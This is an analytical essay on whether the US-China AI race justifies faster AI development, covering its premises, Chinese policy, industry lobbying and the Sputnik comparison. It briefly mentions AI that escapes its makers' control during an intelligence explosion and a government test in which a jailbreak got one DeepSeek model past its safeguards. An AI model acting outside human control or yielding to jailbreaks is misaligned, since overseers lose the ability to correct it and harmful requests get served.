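# The US-China AI race as a reason to build AI, and whether AI gives a military advantage that existing technology does not

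## The race argument and its background

The race argument is the claim that a country should build artificial intelligence (AI) faster, or with fewer restraints, because a rival would otherwise get ahead. In the version that has shaped American policy, the fear is that China will gain a military lead that the United States could not offset with its existing weapons. People who accept the argument disagree about which policies it supports. In September 2026 President Donald Trump used it to play down the need for checks on the industry, as Superville and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. A day earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, had asked the whole industry to slow down, although he too thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

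Most of the dispute concerns large AI models, programs that companies train on enormous collections of text, code and images. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Training and running one takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the work they do. For more than a decade, more compute has produced more capable models, regularly enough that researchers call the pattern scaling laws. American companies design the best chips but depend on factories and toolmakers in allied countries, above all Taiwan and the Netherlands. Washington can therefore restrict China's access through export controls, the US and allied rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Chinese companies can partly make up for a shortage of chips through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's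 abilities.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. The distinction between these and today's frontier models matters because some of the military claims in the race argument concern only superintelligence, while others concern models that companies have already built. A lead is the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's, and a claim about a lead means little unless it specifies the ability being measured.

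### How the argument took shape

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American officials have cited the date ever since. In March 2026 US intelligence agencies warned that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

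Congress meanwhile set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In 2021 it reported that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, dropped the goal of a fixed lead and called for the largest lead possible. The next month the Commerce Department imposed export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

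In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek claimed a training cost of just $6 million, and the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. Six months later the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with "Winning the Race" on its cover and a comparison with the space race in its first paragraph.

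In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI acceleration strategy for the military. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, took the model as proof that AI models now matter strategically to nations. Trump flew to Beijing in May with Nvidia's chief executive, and Anthropic published its own case for an American lead that month. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reported that China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" after the September exchange between Amodei and Trump. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited the White House later that month, and the United States took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, Amodei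 (2026) welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and repeated that the United States should maintain its export controls.

### Five premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The United States and China are competing for the same thing.
2. One of them can get ahead, and stay ahead long enough to use the lead.
3. The lead becomes military power that existing weapons and sensors do not supply and existing deterrents do not cancel.
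4. China holding that power would be worse than the dangers of building faster.
5. Building faster makes that outcome less likely.

Therefore the United States should build faster, or with fewer restraints.

People who make the argument rarely set it out this way, and they emphasise different parts of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early and unusually complete statement of it in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), highlighted his prediction that superintelligence would become the most important US defence project. He gives his reasoning in the chapter on China, *the free world must prevail*.

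Aschenbrenner described a race to superintelligence, though when he wrote he did not think China's government was pursuing it yet. He expected an all-out effort once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", so the race he described was partly a forecast. The White House set a wider goal, global dominance in AI, reasoning that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic described a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of the best models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It ranked capability first but allowed that China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models by putting them to use sooner, which weakens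 the case for putting speed at the frontier above everything else.

A lead lasts only if something stops the follower from copying it, and Anthropic thinks compute does this. A company with more chips can run more experiments, which turn up more efficient training methods. The resulting better models then help develop their successors, so an advantage in chips compounds. Aschenbrenner described a more extreme version of this feedback loop, an "intelligence explosion" in which automated researchers take AI from roughly human level to substantially beyond it within months, and a short head start becomes an enormous lead.

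Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also described leaks of American technology to China. Aschenbrenner thought that someone could pass on the essential recipe for a new model in a one-hour call, and that Chinese spies could easily get it, or the finished model, from poorly guarded American laboratories. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models, smuggling chips, and using restricted chips in data centres abroad. Both therefore argue that an American lead would last if the United States guarded it. Anthropic thinks that tighter rules could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company competes with the Chinese firms it wants Washington to restrict, which is a reason to check its account against others.

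Aschenbrenner gave the most explicit account of how a lead in AI turns into military power. He argued that a country can make up elsewhere for falling behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth aircraft, but not in superintelligence, because superintelligence would speed up all military research at once and fit a century of progress into less than a decade. He compared the resulting advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, in which, by his account, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31, and won the ground war in 100 hours. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would be worth the 20 to 30 years that the coalition had.

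This works only if factories, testing and training speed up along with research. The coalition had spent those decades building its weapons and learning to use them. Aschenbrenner replied that robot factories would multiply and supply the weapons, though he granted that frictions could slow this down. He also thought the advantage would probably be enough to defeat an enemy's nuclear forces, using sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. That would be a decisive military advantage, meaning one so great that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist or credibly threaten retaliation.

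Anthropic argued that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese state could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. It expects a government to deploy new abilities in targeting, hacking or drone coordination "in weeks, not years". The Cipher Brief argued instead that armed forces need years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months has almost no military value. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a tool that finds software flaws is useful on the day it works, while better drone software needs drones, crews and a plan for using them.

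The Action Plan also partly supports the slower estimate. The White House identified slow adoption in large organisations, more than any shortage of models, as today's bottleneck. It wrote that the country must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to keep its military preeminence (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). That is an argument for using AI, and it would hold even if nobody built the next model sooner.

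The first of two arguments that Chinese power would be worse than the dangers of haste concerns tyranny. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and AI could end that dependence. Aschenbrenner pictured robotic police and soldiers that no coup or revolt could turn against their ruler, and Anthropic pointed to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric records to control the population. Aschenbrenner added that he does not favor democracy only for its better values. He does not know which values are right, and he wants to preserve systems that can correct their own mistakes.

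The other strand of the argument is that Chinese laboratories are careless about safety. Anthropic noted that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cited a US government test that used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. One DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Amodei combined the two strands in a passage that Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) quotes and criticises. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would risk creating AI that does things its makers did not intend, and that if they avoided this, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

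Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the state. This is not quite fair, since Amodei raises loss of control first and discusses the drones only on the assumption that China avoids it. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks which abilities a "lead in AI" refers to, how long the lead would last, and how a marginal advantage in a model would become military domination.

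The claim that building faster would help gets the least argument of the five. The White House made this argument most directly, saying that regulation holds back private companies and that the government should therefore remove it, partly by limiting federal AI money for states with burdensome AI rules. Most of the remedies that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic proposed, such as better laboratory security, tighter chip controls and penalties for distillation, would instead slow China down or stop leaks. If Chinese companies learn from each new American model, faster American releases also speed up China.

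Let H be the harm of Chinese dominance and p the amount by which building faster lowers its probability. Let C be the harm of an AI catastrophe and q the amount by which building faster raises its probability. Leaving other effects aside, building faster is worthwhile only if p × H is greater than q × C. Advocates of the race write at length about H but offer very little on p, which matters just as much.

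### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Build faster" can mean quite different things. It can mean that the United States should win outright by reaching some decisive capability first, or that it should keep a margin over China for as long as the competition lasts. The most modest version is that the United States should not halt its own development while China continues. Each version depends on the five premises in a different way.

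| Premise | Win outright | Keep a margin | Do not stop alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Same prize | There is one prize, and a country can win it for good | The two compete in abilities that matter militarily | China would carry on if the United States stopped |
| 2. Lasting lead | Permanent, or long enough to settle the contest | Months or years, which the leader has to keep renewing | China could overtake a country that had stopped |
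| 3. New military power | Decisive, even against nuclear forces | Enough to matter in a war or a crisis | Enough to endanger a country without comparable AI |
| 4. Worse in Chinese hands | Worse than the dangers of an all-out sprint | Worse than the dangers of staying ahead | Worse than the dangers of continuing at some pace |
| 5. Speed helps | Yes, and by a lot | Something must preserve the gap, and slowing China would do | Not needed, so long as stopping would make things worse |

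Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported, and he warned on social media that extra guardrails could undermine the American lead. This is the strongest version of the race argument, and it depends on the strongest form of every premise. Aschenbrenner's account of decisive advantage adds a mechanism that is missing from the slogan. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's objection to the word "race", however, has to settle for a weaker conclusion, because without a finish line there is nothing to win once and for all.

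The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the United States had a lead of six to 12 months and could perhaps extend it. Aschenbrenner values a lead for safety as well as deterrence. He argues that a country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that it still controls its systems, while a country two months ahead could not. In his plan, once its victory was clear, the United States would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on the spread of dangerous AI. On this view, a lead gives a country time to be careful, so wanting one does not imply wanting "fewer restraints".

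Amodei advises against stopping AI development alone. By Bauschard's account, he holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He also wants that lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. But slowing down would use up the lead. If China keeps its pace, a country that is six months ahead and slows by six months has no lead left. Amodei therefore proposes slowing China at the same time, by refusing to sell it advanced chips and by acting against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. In a November essay, he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

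Critics of the race can accept the advice not to stop alone, as Bauschard does. The advice is weakest in assuming that China would carry on at the same speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. If that is roughly right, a slower American frontier would slow the Chinese one too, and the United States could regulate its own companies without necessarily waiting for an agreement with Beijing. This applies only to partial slowdowns, since a country that stopped altogether could still expect a rival to pass it eventually.

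## Whether the United States and China are in a race

The race argument starts from the premise that the United States and China are competing for the same thing. "Race" can refer to at least four kinds of competition, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

| Sense of "race" | What it means | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contest with a finish line | Whoever reaches a certain point first has won, and the competition ends | A point that settles matters for good, and two governments organising their efforts around reaching it |
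| Arms race | Two states build up military power in response to each other, with no set end | Military budgets and orders that rise in answer to the rival's |
| Commercial competition | Companies compete for customers, staff and investment | Price cuts, shifting market shares, and rivalry within each country as well as between them |
| Security dilemma | One state's defensive measures look threatening to another, so that both arm and neither is safer | Measures that each side considers defensive, countermeasures that follow, and signs that either side would do less if it trusted the other |

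An arms race is a pattern of behaviour, and a security dilemma is one possible cause of it. Two states can also arm because one of them intends to attack, in which case reassurance would achieve nothing.

Commercial competition is the easiest to establish. According to The Cipher Brief, ByteDance competes for Chinese consumers with its Doubao chatbot, Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue from deploying AI for businesses, and MiniMax earns roughly 70% from selling access to its models abroad. Some people who talk about winning the race mean winning this market. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares that to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. The United States would lose money and influence if it lost customers to China. But companies can win customers back, so commercial competition doesn't explain why a lead of a few months should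 matter so much.

There is also good evidence that the United States, at least, is in an arms race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins". China's armed forces have written for years about "intelligentised" warfare, so "arms race" is probably the right term. But an arms race can go on for decades without a winner, and the most urgent versions of the race argument depend on a race that ends with one.

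### Is there a finish line?

Critics have long asked where the finish line is. The Intercept (2019) asked what the United States would be beating China at. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) answer that AI competition has no finish line. The space race had one, on the Moon, but they argue that weapons research does not, because other countries with the means to build a new weapon soon copy it. Digital technology is easier to copy than most, so a lead in AI would be temporary. In their view, the leader could make it permanent only by using it to conquer the rival, to wreck the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or to threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. They think officials who want this should say so instead of talking about winning a race.

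The obvious reply is that superintelligence would make this possible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and bases its account on the writings of Aschenbrenner, Amodei and others. The doctrine starts from the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner predicted, in which AI improves itself and a small lead keeps growing. On this view, once the leader can easily disarm any rival, it can shut down every other AI programme by force or the threat of force. The doctrine assumes that the people who built the superintelligence still control it.

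Anthropic presented a commercial version of the idea in a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote. It told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". By 2026 Anthropic was objecting to the word "race" because it suggested a finish line.

Arbel and Tokson agree with believers in the dominance doctrine about what winning would involve but, unlike them, doubt that AI could make it achievable. This is because returns to research usually diminish, and because AI that improves itself would still need hardware, factories and electricity, where China may have the advantage. They expect China to catch up soon after its own systems start improving themselves.

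A simple calculation shows why this disagreement depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that AI ability, on some measure, doubles every year, and that China follows the same path as the United States six months behind. American systems are then always about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. Now suppose that self-improvement makes progress ten times as fast. Six months then contain five doublings, so American systems are 32 times as capable by the time Chinese ones begin to speed up. The lead is still six months, but the gap in ability is much larger, and it stays that large only until some shortage slows the leader down.

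Even with superintelligence, the leader would have to build weapons and then attack or coerce a nuclear-armed rival within a limited period to end the competition. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once an American victory is clear. This is a milder form of the coercion that Arbel and Tokson describe, and it also depends on China believing that it could not resist.

The writer Dan Wang is sceptical for this reason. He thinks Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow an American superintelligence unless its advantage is immediately decisive, and he points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen quotes him in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* and adds that being first with the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet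 Union had built it first. It is less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War, so a temporary lead is worth most to a country that is already at war or willing to start one.

Arbel and Tokson are least convincing on superintelligence. They grant that its strategic advantages could be enormous, but answer that deploying it before anyone knows how to make it reliably follow human goals would be extraordinarily reckless. That may be an excellent reason not to race, but it doesn't show that no country could win by building superintelligence first.

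Their argument works better against the looser idea that whoever builds AGI first has won. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that nobody will be notified when AGI arrives, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. If it does, the competition continued after AGI was built.

### What China says and does

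The United States and China would be racing towards superintelligence only if both were trying to build it, and China's published plans mostly have other goals. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The initiative is meant to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and ease demographic problems, much as the 2015 Internet+ plan promoted internet use. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

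The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less dramatic than "AGI" does to Americans.

In October 2026, China's Communist Party and cabinet issued guidelines that called for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies, more computing power, and full implementation of AI+. The guidelines also warned against "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors and said officials would be held accountable for major losses from blind investment, as The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reported. A government trying to advance AI as fast as possible, whatever the waste, would probably not include those warnings.

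The spending gap supports the same conclusion. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, cited estimates that American companies will spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing in 2027. Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI programme would need. It also compared the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. That comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out Alibaba and other large Chinese companies that can pay for research from their own profits.

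Low spending might also reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. China's strategy could change if it had more compute.

Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which counts against a race to superintelligence but fits with an attempt to lead the world in AI. Their reasons are largely commercial. The Cipher Brief reported that Alibaba released its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business, and that DeepSeek released its models to attract researchers. Beijing gains influence from these releases too. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Xi has proposed an open-source AI community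 for the BRICS group of emerging economies and called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation".

Founders and scientists are more divided than officials. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, doubts that larger language models will achieve it and thinks that it must be able to act in the physical world. On the Brookings podcast, Chan summed up China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is convinced AI will transform the economy but is not organised around one decisive invention.

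### How much of the story is American

The boldest conclusion drawn from this evidence is that the race to AGI is between American companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued this in The Wire China, writing that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. By their account, most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and the country's leaders have not made it a national target. Ó hÉigeartaigh was already worried about talk of a race years earlier. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined how both the rhetoric and a real race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

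In another essay, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting world dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote this and largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that the US government has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is strange for a country in a race to superintelligence. The Trump administration is also divided about the goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

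Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he denies that China is organised around getting there first. His view is consistent with China wanting to lead in AI, which it plainly does. Since 2017, China has aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2018, Xi ordered the country to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Xi attended the World AI Conference in July 2026, which Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took as a sign that AI was becoming a pillar of Chinese geopolitical strategy.

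Edelman thinks both governments use the idea of a race to justify what they want to do. He thinks Americans do this more, whereas in China a race is "more baked into the dynamic". This is hard to reconcile with the view that Americans invented the race.

Talk of AGI and superintelligence has also grown in China since 2025. That autumn Alibaba publicly adopted both as goals, and CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) noted that this challenged the common view of China as interested only in practical applications. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improving AI "a very plain idea". These plans matter more than general remarks about AGI because the dominance doctrine depends on self-improvement.

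Official Chinese comments have mostly treated advanced AI as a danger. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion could produce AI whose goals threatened human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. Chen Yixin, the head of China's top intelligence agency, had already warned of an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power (The News International, *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact*, 2026). It is hard to tell from these warnings whether China is racing, because fear of a technology can make a government hold back or want to control it first.

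American statements also need careful reading. In September 2026 Trump adopted "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). So when Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States leads the world in superintelligence, he was talking about ordinary AI.

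Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim has held up better for the Chinese state than for Chinese companies. Nobody has published evidence of a government programme to reach superintelligence first, though a secret programme would not appear in five-year plans. But several Chinese companies now openly pursue the same goals as their American rivals.

Someone can accept all of this and still argue that the United States should not stop alone, because that argument assumes only that China will continue developing AI. Some direct evidence supports that assumption. In December 2026 Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee for AI strategy, said that development comes first and that fears of losing control are no reason to hold back AI progress. The Russian news site sia.ru relayed his remarks in *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*.

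### Who told Washington there was a race

From the beginning, American companies used the race to seek government money and argue against restrictions. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in government funding so that his company could match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned senators, whom Facebook had an obvious interest in persuading, that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors.

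Defence contractors wanted sales. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan.

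Investors have made similar arguments. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, Andreessen wrote that the greatest single risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a 2024 campaign against a California safety bill. In August 2025 it helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China win. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which would all gain from the build-out he recommended.

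Companies have used the idea of a race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says that the United States must stay ahead and should therefore keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's position suits its business. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that the arms race framing merges economic and national security goals, and that this is a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

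Money does not explain everyone's views. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) noted that the idea had not yet significantly changed policy and that most American politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China. Some officials behind Biden's export controls came from research centres concerned with catastrophic risk, and seem to have sincerely believed that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the others.

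Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, helped fund those centres. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as Transformer discloses. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote Transformer's history, so the two sources are not independent.

### What an interested source is worth

Showing who benefits from the race story does not settle whether China is racing, because a company can profit from a true claim. Chinese technology companies were becoming serious competitors in 2018, whatever Zuckerberg hoped to gain by mentioning them.

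Saying that Beijing is racing to superintelligence is good for an American AI company's business whether or not it is true, so the company's word is very weak evidence of a race. Suppose someone thinks such a race 40% likely, and that the company would say Beijing is racing 95% of the time if it were true and 85% of the time if it were false. With these invented numbers, hearing the company say it should raise the 40% to only about 43%. The same reasoning applies to any claim a speaker would probably make either way, though the speaker's interest in making it is not evidence that the claim is false.

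It is sensible to check claims about Chinese AI against evidence that the speaker does not control, such as Chinese budgets, purchases and planning documents. Such evidence matters most when companies or agencies claim knowledge that the public cannot check. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. Altman's claim of a Chinese Manhattan Project was at least specific enough for officials to investigate.

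According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of superintelligence and urged the whole industry to leave its "default path". This deserves more weight than another warning from him about China would have, because he bought the advertisement and was now speaking against his own interests.

Xi's talk of a symphony deserves about as much skepticism as Wang's talk of a war. A country that is behind has good reasons to praise cooperation and deny that it is racing, especially when its rival controls the supply of chips.

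### How belief in a race can start one

A false belief that the two countries are racing could start a real race. Arbel and Tokson argue that when one country speeds up because it thinks it is racing, the other takes this as a sign of hostile intent and speeds up too. Each round of investment then looks like proof that they were already racing. This pattern is called a security dilemma, and there are some signs of it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses escalate together. American policy can also weaken the people in China who might argue for restraint. After the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard to advocate safety guardrails in China,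 Transformer reported.

Advocates of racing usually reply that China would race whatever the United States did, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. The dates give them some support. China announced its 2030 goal in 2017, and Xi gave his order about core technologies in 2018, years before the United States imposed chip controls in October 2022. The controls cannot have created these ambitions, but may have made them more urgent.

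Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would drop the language of a race. In a report that CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises, he argues that powerful Chinese models threaten American security whichever country is ahead, and that officials should measure this danger directly. For example, a model that can help someone break into a power grid is just as dangerous even if an American company has a better one.

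A security dilemma should ease when one side offers reassurance, and the sale of H200 chips to China is a small test of this. Washington loosened its controls on the chips, but the guidelines Beijing issued in October 2026 still called for technological self-reliance, as VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* reported. This is weak evidence against the idea that China is merely reacting to the United States. However, the United States kept many of its other restrictions, and Chinese planners had good reason to expect that it might reverse its decision on the H200.

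## The comparison with the space race

Americans who talk about an AI race often have the space race in mind. The White House wrote in its AI Action Plan, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, that the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race." The comparison is encouraging because the United States reached the Moon first, but it supports the race argument only if getting there first made the country safer and AI is similar enough for the same thing to happen again.

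### Sputnik and the "Sputnik moment"

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It was a metal ball 22 inches across with a radio transmitter inside. The satellite was harmless, but Americans worried about the R-7 rocket that had carried it. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could presumably also deliver a nuclear warhead to an American city.

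The Soviet rocket was less of a threat than it looked, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*. It was so powerful because Soviet engineers had not learned to make small instruments and warheads. The warheads did not yet fit in the nose cone, and the guidance was too poor to hit a target reliably. In September 1956 the US Army had fired a rocket high enough to launch a satellite, and a Pentagon official told President Dwight Eisenhower that the Army could have put one in orbit a year or more earlier. Eisenhower had never treated satellites as a race. He also knew from secret spy-plane photographs that the Soviet Union was at most a few months ahead in long-range missiles. He could not publish the photographs, and he eventually accepted about $2 billion of extra defence spending that he thought unnecessary. The first American satellite went up less than four months after Sputnik.

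The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, whom the book cites, argues that most Americans never panicked. In his view, politicians and journalists created the crisis, and defence companies and scientists joined in because they saw a chance to get more government money.

Marc Andreessen described DeepSeek's R1 as AI's Sputnik moment. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, had already applied the phrase to DeepSeek before R1 was released and more than two weeks before the markets fell, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *The real DeepSeek revelation*. Andreessen's colleague Alex Rampell gave the phrase a hopeful meaning. His *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025) describes Sputnik as a wake-up call that led to the Moon landing and to decades of American dominance in science and engineering.

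Others rejected the label. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought it revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* reserved the term for a case in which China surpasses the United States. That might happen slowly, if Chinese companies put cheap models to better use across the economy, or suddenly, if another approach that Chinese scientists are exploring, such as brain-inspired AI, overtook large models. Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, called R1 a Sputnik moment that "sputtered".

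Sputnik would barely pass RUSI's test. The Soviet Union had no significant lead over the United States in missiles. It had shown the public an impressive ability, and politicians mistook this for a general lead. R1 had a similar effect, so the label fits better than its critics allow, but that is little reason for alarm. Unlike R1, Sputnik relied on a rocket from a nuclear weapons programme. A space-policy analyst in National Review, criticising an earlier president's use of the phrase, pointed out that both countries were then building rockets to bombard each other.

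### Johnson's forecast

Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, made the boldest claim about what the winner would gain. He spoke to Democratic senators on 7 January 1958, according to a chronology from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). He told them that an "urgent race" for outer space had begun, that it mattered more than the race for missiles, and that the winners would be "masters of infinity". The Space Review's *LBJ's Space Race* quotes him as saying that "control of space means control of the world" and that the winners could cause drought and flood, raise the sea level, and divert the Gulf Stream so that temperate countries froze.

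He had political reasons for saying so. His aide George Reedy had urged him "to plunge heavily into this one", partly because it would help the Democrats. But serious people held similar views. An Air Force general predicted that the Moon would be a military rocket base within ten years, and John F. Kennedy agreed during his 1960 presidential campaign that control of space would bring control of the Earth.

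Eisenhower's science advisers had looked into such ideas within three months of Johnson's speech. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Introduction to Outer Space* (1958) used the example of a satellite carrying a bomb. A bomb released from a satellite stays in orbit because it is already moving at orbital speed. Sending it straight down would take a rocket as large as an intercontinental missile. A small push would bring it down gradually, but the crew would have to release it from a moving platform halfway round the world from the target. A missile launched from the ground would be a better way to deliver the bomb. The advisers expected the real military uses of space to be communications, reconnaissance and weather forecasting.

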